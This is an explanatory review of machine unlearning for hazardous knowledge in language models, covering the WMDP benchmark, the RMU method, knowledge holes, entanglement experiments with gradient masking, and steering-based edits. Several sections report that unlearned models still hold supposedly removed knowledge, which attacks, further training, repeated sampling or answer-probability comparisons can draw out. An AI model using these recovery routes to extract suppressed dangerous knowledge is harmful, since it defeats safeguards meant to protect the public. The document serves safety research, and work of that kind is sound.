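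The team then dropped every question that experts flagged as sensitive. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts examined each question in those fields. Outside lawyers helped check the test against US export controls.

WMDP contains only knowledge that Li and colleagues considered safe to publish, and some of it has good uses. For example, it covers viral vectors, the modified viruses that some gene therapies need to carry genetic material into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefit but argue that the general public gains little from this information and that spreading it could do harm. They may be right about the general public, but a doctor who wants to explain gene therapy to a patient would lose useful information. So when a model's WMDP score falls, part of what counts as success may be the loss of useful knowledge. Li and colleagues limited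 this problem by asking mainly about offensive knowledge, and they warn that unlearning defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, could interfere with good uses.

### How RMU works

RMU trains a model on two kinds of text. On hazardous text, it pushes the activations at one chosen layer towards a meaningless target. On harmless text, it tries to hold them where they were. Let h' be the activation of the model in training, and h the activation of an untouched copy for the same token at the same layer. Before training, the developer draws a random vector u of length one, which stays fixed, and chooses a number c. The forget loss is the average, over the tokens of the forget set, of

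|h' − c u|²

The retain loss is the average, over the tokens of the retain set, of

|h' − h|²

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

(forget loss) + α × (retain loss)

where α sets how strongly to protect the harmless text. If the forget loss ever reached zero, every token of every hazardous text would have the same activation, c u, and the later layers would have no way to distinguish one hazardous sentence from another. The length of the target matters as well as its direction. In Li and colleagues' experiments, later layers seemed to have difficulty processing activations that had become much longer in an earlier layer. (The objective that Atil and colleagues used for hazardous knowledge is similar, but it only turns the activation.) RMU changes the weights of just three layers, the chosen one and the two before it.

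In an invented example with two numbers per activation, u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so the target is (6, 8). The activation for a hazardous passage starts at (3, 1), which gives a forget loss of 3² + 7² = 58. One adjustment of the weights moves it to (4, 3) and halves the loss to 2² + 5² = 29. The same adjustment moves the activation for a passage about the Roman Empire from (2, 1) to (2.2, 1.1), which gives a retain loss of 0.05. With α = 100, this adds 5 to the total loss. The total still falls from 58 to 34, so the adjustment counts as an improvement in training.

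Suppose the adjustment also moves a lecture on vaccines from (2.8, 0.9) to (3.6, 2.5). If the lecture were the retain text, its loss would be 3.2, or 320 after multiplying by α, and training would not make the adjustment. But the lecture is in neither set, so moving it adds nothing to the loss.

Something like this could easily happen with the texts Li and colleagues used. The forget set for biology consisted of biomedical papers from the PubMed database that the question writers had used as sources. The one for cybersecurity consisted of passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles on all sorts of subjects. A lecture on vaccines probably has more in common with the PubMed papers than with most of Wikipedia.

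Li and colleagues had collected retain sets of ordinary biology and computing texts but didn't use them, because RMU worked better when the retain texts were quite different from the forget texts. With similar texts, training tended to restore what it was supposed to remove. The ordinary biology texts apparently protected some of the hazardous biology too, as one would expect if a model stores the two together.

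The WMDP Benchmark does not try to unlearn chemistry. It offers its chemistry questions as a way to measure hazardous knowledge, but leaves open whether the benefit of removing that knowledge would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. This caution is understandable, because its account of the risk includes the solubility, density and stability of compounds, which every chemistry student has to learn. The RMU results are therefore no evidence that a developer can remove knowledge of chemical weapons without unacceptable damage to the model's other abilities.

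### The original results

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models and, on the smallest model, Zephyr-7B, compared it with three earlier unlearning methods. WMDP and MMLU scores are percentages, and a model that guessed would be expected to score 25%. MT-Bench measures how well a model holds a conversation.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
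| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 8.17 |

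RMU was a large improvement over LLMU, which left Zephyr barely able to hold a conversation even though it retained most of its hazardous biology knowledge. RMU removed 84% of Zephyr's above-chance score on hazardous biology but only 3% of its above-chance score on MMLU. The larger models also lost most of their scores on hazardous knowledge and little of their scores on general knowledge.

The damage shows up in the MMLU subjects nearest to the target. Li and colleagues found that Zephyr's scores in college biology and college computer science held up, but its scores in virology and computer security dropped greatly. They concluded that RMU removes too much, because it removes introductory knowledge of virology and computer security along with the hazardous knowledge. A nurse who asks how a virus spreads, or an office manager who wants to protect a network, needs that introductory knowledge.

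The overall MMLU score hides this because it covers 57 subjects. Suppose each subject counts equally and Zephyr starts at 58.1% in all of them. If two subjects fall to 25% and the other 55 don't change, the average is

(55 × 58.1 + 2 × 25) / 57 ≈ 56.9

A model could lose everything it knew about virology and computer security, and its average MMLU score would fall by only 1.2 points. The actual drop was 1.0 points, so anyone who read only the average would conclude that the model had lost almost nothing.

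How far the damage spreads depends on the model and the settings. Zephyr retained its knowledge of college biology, but when Ashuach and colleagues applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on high-school and college biology fell by 9 points. Li and colleagues attribute part of the problem to their choice of retain set, since a model can't learn which virology to keep from Wikipedia articles. If they are right, better retain texts should help. Newer methods are also designed to protect neighbouring subjects directly. Whether the model's shared internal structure causes such damage is a separate question that needs a controlled experiment.

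### Searching for knowledge holes

MMLU's subjects were chosen before these models were unlearned, so the benchmark can miss damage that falls between subjects. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for damage instead of relying on fixed subjects. They define a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly, and whose answer isn't in the forget set.

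Ko and colleagues began with harmless knowledge close to the forget set, which they call adjacent knowledge. They had a language model pick out keywords from each harmful text and write harmless questions around them. If a harmful text gives instructions for mixing two substances, for example, the questions might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking, or about one of the substances in a harmless setting.

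To find damage further from the forget set, Ko and colleagues trained a second model, Llama-2-7B, to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. It started from questions about both the forget set and the retain set. A judging model gave it no reward for an invalid question, some reward for a valid question that got a poor answer, and the full 10 points for a valid question that got gibberish. Extra rewards for variety stopped it from repeating itself. Over many rounds, it learned to write harmless questions on topics with no obvious connection to the forget set. The researchers call knowledge of these topics latent knowledge, and they kept the questions that earned the full 10 points.

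Ko and colleagues tested four unlearning methods in the settings other researchers had designed them for. For RMU, they used the model that Li and colleagues had released, and generated 1,000 adjacent questions from 200 of the hazardous biology texts. The other three methods train directly on the model's outputs to make it worse at the forget set. Here the forget set was 50 harmful texts on topics such as weapons, drug abuse and banned substances, from which they generated 200 adjacent questions before filtering. They trained these models until a classifier no longer labeled any of their answers on the forget set as harmful.

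A judging model then rated the answers from 1 to 10. The lowest rating usually meant that an answer was incomplete or unintelligible. Among questions that the original model could answer, the unlearned models' answers got the lowest rating on 75.2% of the adjacent questions and 98.7% of the latent ones.

The 98.7% failure rate is good evidence that unlearned models have gaps in unrelated subjects, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter one. Ko and colleagues selected the latent questions because an unlearned model had failed them, so a failure rate near 100% is expected. If researchers try 10,000 questions and keep the 100 worst, a failure rate of 98.7% among those 100 is compatible with a rate of about 1% overall.

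The 75.2% figure is more informative because the question writer never consulted the unlearned model. But it applies only to questions built around words from harmful texts. Training also continued until no harmful answer remained, which may have caused more damage than a more cautious developer would accept.

The method understates the damage in one respect, because it filters out any question that a forget text could help to answer. Some of the hazardous biology papers explain what COVID-19 is, so if a model can no longer explain it to a patient, the method doesn't count that as a knowledge hole, though the patient would probably consider it a loss.

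Ko and colleagues also tried to repair the holes. They retrained models on the failed questions, or added those questions to the retain set, repeated the unlearning and searched again. With both approaches, better answers to the harmless questions meant less removal of harmful content, and new holes appeared as the old ones closed. A developer who protects a model's knowledge of vaccines may therefore damage its knowledge of another harmless subject.

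Besides the choice of subjects, the test format is another explanation for the contrast with MMLU. A model too damaged to write a good paragraph can still choose the right letter on a multiple-choice test. Ko and colleagues asked for written answers, and they warn that multiple-choice tests may overestimate how much knowledge an unlearned model has kept.

### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Multiple-choice tests can also make a model look as if it has lost dangerous knowledge that it still holds. To check their own models for this, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the activations, but the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated attack on one question from each of the two subjects. It extracted the answers from the original Yi-34B within 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500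 steps.

Li and colleagues took this as a sign that RMU does more than mask knowledge. But two questions are a small sample, and a simple classifier can find only information that the model stores in a simple form. They also acknowledged that RMU, which changes only three layers, might obscure knowledge more than unlearn it.

Deeb and Roger (2024) pointed out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that nobody knew whether unlearning removed information from the weights or just made it harder to reach. To test this, they checked whether models could regain supposedly removed facts that could not be deduced from anything the test supplied. According to 新智元, accuracy on these facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

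In the second part of their neuron study, Shone and Dunlap examined published models that other researchers had trained to forget WMDP's cybersecurity material. They wanted to know how each family of methods lowers a model's score and whether the facts are still there, and they judged that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. 新智元 reports the figures. Shone and Dunlap scored 23 unlearned models in two ways. In the usual test, the model picks A, B, C or D, and some of the models did little better than chance. In the other, the researchers removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the wording of each answer. In that test, 14 of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

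A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true of one model. Suppose that after unlearning, a model is equally likely to pick any of the four letters on every question. It would score 25%, as if it knew nothing. Without letters to choose from, it might still assign the text of the right answer twice the probability of any wrong one. In that case, unlearning has disrupted the model's ability to name the letter of an answer it still knows.

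The 14 models rank the right answer first more than half the time, well above the 25% expected by chance, but they may still have lost some of the knowledge. Some right answers may also be recognisable from their wording alone, as in the 2024 biology experiment. The other nine models may have lost the knowledge, or may retain it in a form that this comparison doesn't detect.

Shone and Dunlap's analysis of the models' internals strengthens the case. 新智元 describes two ways in which the knowledge stays hidden. In some models, the internal computation goes wrong whenever the model reads cybersecurity text. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test work this way. In other models, the right answer seems to take shape about halfway through the layers, but the last layers suppress it. Four methods do this, and they do it crudely, by making a group of neurons that fire on all kinds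 of text fire 3 to 50 times as strongly as before, or hundreds of times as strongly with one of the methods, TAR.

The trigger is close to what RMU's loss rewards. The forget loss falls when a model's activations move to c u on text that resembles the forget set, and no term in the loss rewards erasing facts. A model can therefore lower the forget loss by learning to recognise hazardous-looking text and scrambling whatever comes next, without erasing the facts.

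This would also help explain the knowledge holes. If the trigger responds to vocabulary, a harmless question that contains a word from a harmful text could set it off, and the model would produce gibberish, as Ko and colleagues often found. The same mechanism could then hide dangerous knowledge and block answers to harmless questions. If so, some of the harmless knowledge that seems lost is probably still in the weights too. Ko and colleagues measured what models write, so their "holes" may be a mix of lost knowledge and blocked answers, though the user gets a useless answer either way.

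A trigger of this kind can't easily explain gaps in the model's knowledge of subjects unrelated to the forget set. Neurons that fire too strongly might explain them, if they do so on ordinary text as well as on text about cybersecurity. This is speculation, but three of the four methods that Ko and colleagues tested resemble those that suppress answers in the last layers.

### The same gap with invented facts

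Real hazardous knowledge has no clear boundary, so it is hard to say exactly what a model should have forgotten. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, avoided this problem in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* by using invented facts. They taught a small Llama model about 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers for each, then used six methods to make it forget some of them.

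The standard measure, Forget Quality, compares the unlearned model with a model that learned about every author except the forgotten ones. A value near 1 means the two models respond similarly to questions about the forgotten authors. Two of the methods work through the prompt rather than the weights, and their Forget Quality fell to nearly zero as the number of forgotten authors grew to 20. The other four, including RMU, change the weights, and several scored above 0.91.

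Gupta and colleagues then gave those four models prompts designed to draw out facts about two authors the models were supposed to have forgotten. Before unlearning, 87.5% of the model's responses contained some of the information. After unlearning, between 72.8% and 84.3% did, depending on the method, so even the best method lowered the rate by only about a sixth. The team's post on the Microsoft Research blog, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), distinguishes information that looks forgotten from information that is hard to recover.

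The percentages are less exact than they look because they come from 40 questions about two authors, and a judging model counted a response as a leak even if it revealed only part of the answer. When the researchers checked ten of its decisions by hand, they agreed with seven. A judge this lenient would probably count some lucky guesses as leaks even from a model that had never read about these authors, so the small difference from 87.5% is more informative than the rates themselves.

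Gupta and colleagues also asked the models plain questions in seven other languages, including Hindi and Japanese, and only 2.95% of the answers leaked the hidden information.

The result matters for hazardous knowledge because the invented authors were chosen to be easy to separate from the model's other knowledge. Knowledge of viruses supports the rest of biology, but no other knowledge in the model should depend on the birthplace of a writer who never existed. Even so, unlearning mostly hid the facts instead of removing them. Entanglement therefore can't be the only reason unlearning fails to remove knowledge, and a method that avoided damaging nearby subjects could still leave the dangerous knowledge in place.

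Evaluators often check only a model's most likely answer, whereas chatbots usually draw each answer at random from the likely ones. *Leak@k* found that with this random sampling, supposedly forgotten information reappeared after almost all existing unlearning methods. If the information appeared in one answer in 20, a test of the most likely answer would probably miss it, but about 50 of every 1,000 people who asked the question would see it.

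Feng, Xu and colleagues raise a serious objection to some of this evidence in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*. They show that some tests of hidden knowledge give the model a good deal of new information, so it may answer correctly because it learned the answer during the test. They also found that results vary a lot between tasks, so a conclusion from one task may not hold for another.

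This is a good reason to distrust any test that trains the model further, although Deeb and Roger guarded against it by checking facts that the test didn't give away. It is a weaker reason to distrust the comparison of answer probabilities, which doesn't change the model and gives it only the four answers that every multiple-choice test contains. The point about tasks applies more widely. Shone and Dunlap tested cybersecurity and Gupta and colleagues tested invented authors, so the results for biology might be different.

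### Reading a low WMDP score beside a stable MMLU score

Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, while a model with a high score may still be harmless if it can't combine what it knows into a plan. The claim about high scores still seems right, but the claim about low scores now holds only when the score is low because the knowledge is gone.

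Four models with very different problems could produce almost the same pair of scores. The percentages below are invented, for a model that started at 64 on WMDP biology, 58 on MMLU and 50 on virology. The last column shows the share of WMDP questions on which the model gives the highest probability to the wording of the right answer.

| State of the model | WMDP biology | MMLU | Virology | Right wording ranked first |
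|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge gone, virology intact | 30 | 57 | 49 | 28 |
| Hazardous knowledge and virology both gone | 30 | 57 | 26 | 28 |
| Hazardous knowledge hidden, virology intact | 30 | 57 | 49 | 58 |
| Hazardous knowledge hidden, virology blocked | 30 | 57 | 26 | 58 |

A developer wants the first model, but WMDP and MMLU scores alone can't distinguish it from the fourth, which has kept the dangerous knowledge and lost the useful knowledge. The virology score helps show whether the useful knowledge survived, and the comparison of wordings helps show whether the dangerous knowledge did. Both tests take little extra work because the questions already exist. However, a model in the top row might still have dangerous knowledge that the comparison of wordings misses. A model that chooses the right letters in virology might also write gibberish when a student asks it to explain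 them, so someone has to read its written answers too.

The usual pair of scores still shows that the model no longer gives hazardous answers when asked in the standard way, and that the method hasn't wrecked the model, as LLMU wrecked Zephyr. For a company that keeps its weights private, such unlearning may be worth having as one safeguard among several, because most users ask straightforward questions and can't alter the model. It is worth much less for a model whose weights anyone can download, because every copy contains the hidden knowledge.

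WMDP also can't directly test the knowledge that its experts screened out. Even if a model has lost everything the benchmark covers, researchers have to assume that it has lost the more dangerous knowledge too. Li and colleagues have some evidence for that assumption, but outside researchers can't easily check it because the questions they would need are too dangerous to publish.

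## A controlled test of whether entanglement causes the damage

When RMU removed hazardous biology from Zephyr, it also removed introductory virology. Entanglement could cause damage like this, but so could a crude algorithm or a badly chosen retain set. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to take several models that differ in how entangled their knowledge is, and in as little else as possible, and unlearn the same subject from each in the same way.

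### Why earlier studies could not isolate the cause

An unlearning experiment combines a model, some data and an algorithm. Earlier studies of entanglement kept the model fixed and changed the data or the algorithm.

In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) varied which images they made image classifiers forget. They sorted the training images by how far their activations lay from the overall average, then took forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the list. These sets had low, medium or high entanglement with the remaining images. Every algorithm they tried did worse on the highly entangled sets. But because the sets contained different images, they may also have differed in how strongly the classifier had memorised them. Classifiers tend to memorise unusual images, and the same study found that memorised images are harder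 to forget.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, added a term to the training loss that pushes the activations of forget texts away from those of retain texts. This reduced entanglement by up to 88% and improved the overall unlearning score in all 25 combinations of method and benchmark. But a new loss term can change other things besides entanglement. Tang and Khanna also trained a model with only this term before applying an ordinary unlearning method, and the later unlearning improved. That comes close to testing whether entanglement causes the damage, but the preliminary training already uses the forget texts, so it might do some of the forgetting itself.

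### How selective gradient masking works

Wybitul and colleagues kept the data and the algorithms fixed and changed the model. They used selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed to remove a capability (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025).

In ordinary training, a program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error in predicting a text. These numbers form the gradient, which the program uses to adjust the weights. Masking sets part of the gradient to zero, so the text has no effect on the corresponding weights.

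In each of the 16 layers, Wybitul and colleagues reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 units, called heads, that make up the layer's attention. Together these form the biology subnetwork. What happens in a masked training step depends on the text:

| Text | Biology subnetwork during reading | Weights that the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| All biology articles | On | Only the biology subnetwork |
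| A random 10% of other articles | Off | Only the rest of the model |
| The remaining 90% of other articles | On | All weights |

The whole model processes an article about bacteria, using everything it has learned about English, but only the biology subnetwork learns from the article. For a random 10% of other articles, the program sets the subnetwork's weights to zero, so the rest of the model has to learn to predict text about history or football without it. The remaining articles, including most of those on medicine and chemistry, train the model in the usual way.

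Wybitul and colleagues trained six models on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, of which biology articles made up about 3.7%. The models had the same size and design but used masking in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. The masked steps always came last, so the 20% model trained normally for about 7,750 steps and then with masking for about 1,940.

Wybitul and colleagues put the masked steps at the end of training because masking affects more than the texts it targets. In *Gradient Routing*, the paper that introduced the parent method, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) confined what a model learned about the word "California" to a single number in each activation. After training, that number was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had never routed those words there. They call this absorption. Once part of a model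 starts to specialise, related material tends to collect there without any masking. If the masked steps had been scattered throughout training, even a small share of them would have separated biology strongly, and the six models would have been too similar.

Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved weights after training, but Wybitul and colleagues left them in place and gave the unlearning algorithms no information about where they were.

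### Measuring how far apart two subjects are

To check that masking had worked, Wybitul and colleagues took test articles on two subjects at a time and ran them through each model. They averaged the last layer's activations over each text and scaled the result to length one, so that each text became a point and each subject became a cloud of points. They then compared the two clouds using three measures.

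The variance entanglement score, which comes from Zhao and colleagues, is

(spread within cloud A + spread within cloud B) / (separation between the clouds)

The spread is the average squared distance of a cloud's points from their own average. The separation is the average squared distance of the two clouds' averages from the overall average. In an invented example, two biology texts are at 1 and 3 on a line, and two history texts are at 5 and 7. Each cloud has a spread of 1, and the separation is 4, so the score is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. If the history texts move to 3 and 5, the separation falls to 1 and the score rises to 2, so a higher score means more entanglement.

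This score can miss differences in shape. If one cloud formed a ring around the other, their averages could coincide and they would score as completely entangled, even though no points overlapped. The maximum mean discrepancy would detect the difference because it compares individual texts. It is large when texts resemble others on their own subject much more than texts on the other subject.

The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other. This is hard to calculate in many dimensions, so Wybitul and colleagues projected the clouds onto 512 random directions, calculated the squared distance along each, and averaged the results.

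On all three measures, biology moved further from the other subjects as the share of masked steps grew. The biggest change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fell into two groups of three, one more entangled than the other. Biology separated from the adjacent subjects (medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences) only about two thirds as much as it did from distant subjects. The adjacent subjects also drifted away from the distant ones, though a quarter to a third as much as biology did. Masking had treated adjacent and distant subjects identically, so Wybitul and colleagues suspect absorption, since medical articles contain a good deal of unlabelled biology.

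The measures use only the last layer, so they can miss entanglement between two subjects that are far apart there but might share many neurons earlier in the model. RMU, one of the unlearning methods in the experiment, scrambles activations at layer 7.

### Damage at equal forgetting

Wybitul and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to each model. The first, weighted gradient ascent, trains the model to get worse at predicting biology texts and better at predicting retain texts. It concentrates on the words in biology texts that the model predicts most confidently. The second, weight divergence regularisation, trains on the retain texts while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values. Its loss has no term for biology, and the model forgets biology because nothing in the training preserves it. The third is RMU.

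A method can always cause less damage by removing less knowledge, so a fair comparison has to hold forgetting constant. Wybitul and colleagues tried four to six settings of each method, with five runs per setting, for a total of 480 runs. They stopped a run when the model's error on biology rose slightly above that of a model trained without biology articles, because any further increase would reflect general damage. From the remaining results, they took the best trade-offs between forgetting and damage and compared the models where error on biology had risen by 0.4. At that point, a model typically gives the correct next token about two thirds of its former probability.

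The table compares the model trained without masking with the least entangled models.

| Unlearning method | Damage to distant subjects without masking | Damage to adjacent subjects without masking |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times as much | Somewhat more |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear difference |

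Weighted gradient ascent gives the strongest evidence. The damage it caused fell sharply where the measured entanglement did, so the models split into the same two groups of three as they had on the entanglement measures. If the damage depended on some other property that changed steadily with the amount of masking, one would expect it to fall steadily.

The result for weight divergence regularisation is weak by itself because the margins of error overlap. RMU's ratio is large, but it compares very small amounts of damage, about a hundredth of those caused by weight divergence regularisation. Entanglement alone also doesn't explain why the model with 20% masking did about as well under RMU as the least entangled models. Still, all three methods did less damage to distant subjects in the less entangled models.

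### Medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences

The damage was greater in the adjacent subjects than in distant subjects such as history. One reason is that the adjacent subjects are closer to biology, but some of the damage may come from the design of the experiment, because the retain set contained no articles on them.

Less entanglement helped even without such protection. Under weighted gradient ascent, the adjacent subjects lost about a quarter as much in the less entangled models as in the model without masking. Under weight divergence regularisation, the averages were in the expected order, but the margins of error overlapped again. Under RMU, the results for different models were largely the same. Wybitul and colleagues have no firm explanation for this, but they think the damage was too small for them to detect an order, not that there was no order.

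Larger models also lose more knowledge of nearby subjects than of distant ones. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) used three algorithms to make Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B unlearn groups of Wikipedia passages. With plain gradient ascent, which does nothing to protect other knowledge, Llama's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose 5.2-fold on the forgotten passages, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same subject and 2.4-fold on passages about different subjects. The order was the same for every combination of model and algorithm, although the other algorithms did far less damage.

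On multiple-choice questions, the damage varied less with closeness to the forgotten material. Llama's accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forgotten passages, 3.6 on the same subject and 2.9 on other subjects. Closeness inside the model also matters, as *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) shows that retained texts lose more when their activations are closer to those of the forget set. These studies found greater damage to closer material within individual models, whereas Wybitul and colleagues changed how close the subjects were and saw the damage change.

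### What else could explain the result

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed more than entanglement. It also concentrates biology in a small set of weights, so an unlearning algorithm might do less damage because most of what it has to change is in one place. The algorithm could find those weights without being given their location. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories and reserved some weights for Spanish. When they later gave it Spanish text without masking, the gradient in the reserved weights was much stronger than it was for English text. An algorithm that follows the gradient could find the biology weights in the same way.

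The models also differed in their prediction error before unlearning. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model against its own starting point, which is reasonable but may not correct for these differences. If a masked model had learned biology less thoroughly, the same rise in error might reflect a different amount of forgetting.

Chance is a smaller concern. The test used only six models, one for each amount of masking, and the repeated runs varied only the unlearning. If masking had no effect, the three models with the most masking would still be the three least damaged in one case out of 20. The fourfold difference and clear gap between the groups make chance a less likely explanation, but a second set of models would be better evidence.

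It is less clear how far the result applies to dangerous knowledge in large models. The models tested have about a thirtieth as many weights as Llama-3.1-8B. Shilov and colleagues considered models that small unable to give meaningful results on WMDP, so both teams relied on prediction error, which doesn't show whether a model can answer a doctor's question or help plan an attack.

The target was also much broader than a real developer's would be. Wybitul and colleagues removed all of biology, including birdwatching and botany, and tried to keep everything else. A developer worried about biological weapons would want to remove only a small part of biology, and would have to divide subjects such as virology, where dangerous and useful facts are much closer together. Entanglement probably matters at least as much there, but separating the two kinds of knowledge during training would be harder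 because somebody would first have to label them.

### Does it help to know where the knowledge is?

If concentration explains the result, then confining unlearning to the weights that hold the knowledge should reduce damage in other models too. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this in two models of 7 to 8 billion weights in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025). They first taught each model facts about invented authors, adjusting all the weights. Then they taught it about more invented authors but changed only a randomly chosen 10% of the neurons' value lists, so they knew where the new facts were stored.

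Lee and colleagues tried to remove the new facts by changing either those value lists or another random 10%. With four unlearning methods, including RMU, changing the correct lists gave no reliably better trade-off between forgetting and retention than changing the others. One method in Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.619 with the correct lists and a slightly better 0.625 with the others. They conclude that a model can forget the same fact through changes in many different places.

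Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, got a more encouraging result. They stored personal details of invented people in known weights of models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They scored how well each unlearning method concentrated its changes on the weights holding the details to be removed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a simple method given the location scored 0.915. The simple method made the model forget the addresses about as well as the best existing method did and preserved other details well, and fewer addresses resurfaced after further training. For numerical details such as phone numbers, however, the best existing method was just as good at preventing resurfacing.

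The two results may differ because of what else the chosen weights stored. Boglioni and colleagues stored the details to be removed and the details to be kept in separate weights. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, training on facts about earlier authors had changed all the weights, including those that later received the new facts. Changing only the weights that held the new facts could therefore still damage facts about other authors. If this explanation is correct, targeting the right weights helps mainly when they store little else of value, which is nearly the same as saying that entanglement matters. But the experiments also used different algorithms and different kinds of facts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

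The stage of recall that a method targets also matters. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts that three open models had learned in their original training, such as which sport an athlete plays. They compared changing the layers that look up a fact with changing the parts that most affect the final answer. After they replaced athletes' sports with wrong ones, further training brought back about 20% of the original facts when they had changed the lookup layers, and up to 63% when they had changed the other parts. In a separate test, changing the lookup layers also had slightly fewer side effects on similar facts. The parts closest to the answer mostly seem to extract and format information, so changing them can leave the fact itself in the model.

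Concentration may still partly explain what Wybitul and colleagues found. It is less convincing as the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues had placed the facts in a small set of weights and gained nothing by targeting those weights.

### Facts that share a passage

How training text is written can also make facts harder to separate. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models facts about invented people. Some models learned each fact from its own short text, and others learned the same facts from paragraphs that combined several. The researchers then tried to remove the same facts from both groups of models.

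A trade-off score of 0.5 means the model loses the targeted facts and the others at about the same rate. When the two were in separate texts, scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. When they were mixed in the same paragraph, scores were close to 0.5 in all but one of the main combinations of model, dataset and algorithm, so unlearning a person's birthplace also tended to remove their profession. Unlearning worked better when it targeted everything in a paragraph, or when each fact had its own sentence within the paragraph.

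Since the facts and the algorithms stayed the same, these differences must come from how the models had learned the facts. This agrees with the masking experiment, although Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri did not measure entanglement inside the models. They suggest that the wording of a mixed paragraph links its facts, so a model learns them together. They added the facts by further training existing models, so the effect might differ for knowledge from a model's original training.

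Unlearning was also harder when the models had been trained on several paraphrases of the facts to be removed but only one version of the facts to be kept. It was easier when the training data included paraphrases of only the facts to be kept, or of all the facts.

Scientific literature is probably a difficult case on both counts. A paper about a pathogen may explain in one paragraph how it spreads, how it damages tissue and how doctors treat it, and other papers and textbooks repeat much of this in different words. A developer who wants to remove only one of these facts from a trained model can't go back and move it to a separate sentence in the training data.

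## Edits designed to spare related knowledge

A developer who can't retrain a model from scratch can still design an edit that suppresses a harmful use and protects the related benign knowledge. Researchers have no settled name for this approach, but one could call it refinement steering.

### Repairing the judo example

The judo lesson lost 36% of its martial-arts reading because the violence direction, v = (1, 0), has a cosine of 0.6 with the martial-arts direction, m = (0.6, 0.8). An obvious repair is to take the martial-arts part out of v before using it:

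v − (v · m)m = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

Dividing this vector by its length, 0.8, gives the corrected direction w = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to m. The judo passage's activation, (3, 4), has a component along w of 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, so ablating w leaves the activation unchanged.

A purely violent passage with the activation (5, 0) has a reading of 4 along w. Ablating w changes it to

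(5, 0) − 4 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1.8, 2.4)

Its violence reading falls from 5 to 1.8, so 36% of the violence survives. Ablating v would have removed all of it.

The two figures of 36% match because both are the square of the cosine, c. Plain ablation removes all of the violence reading, along with a fraction c² of the judo lesson's judo reading. Corrected ablation keeps the whole judo reading but leaves a fraction c² of the violence reading. With a cosine of 0.1, the correction hardly matters because that fraction is only 1%. With a cosine of 0.9, it saves 81% of the judo reading but leaves 81% of the violence reading.

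The violent passage's remaining activation, (1.8, 2.4), is also misleading because it is exactly 3m, the activation of a short judo lesson. The later layers in this example can no longer distinguish the two, though a real model has thousands of other dimensions that might preserve the difference.

Subtracting more of w doesn't solve the problem. Subtracting 6.25w lowers the violent passage's violence reading to 0, but it also moves the judo passage from (3, 4) to (−2, 7.75). The judo passage's martial-arts reading stays at 5, but its violence reading falls to −2, a value that ordinary text may never produce.

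In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) call this kind of repair "vector calibration". They examined a method that removes the part of a refusal direction that is linked to mistaken refusals, and found that it still shifted the activations of harmless requests considerably. Goyal and Daumé's perpendicular steering vector didn't fully prevent side effects either.

### Protecting many directions at once

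Knowledge of martial arts or network security spans far more than one direction. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) protects hundreds of directions at once by making only weight changes that are orthogonal to them.

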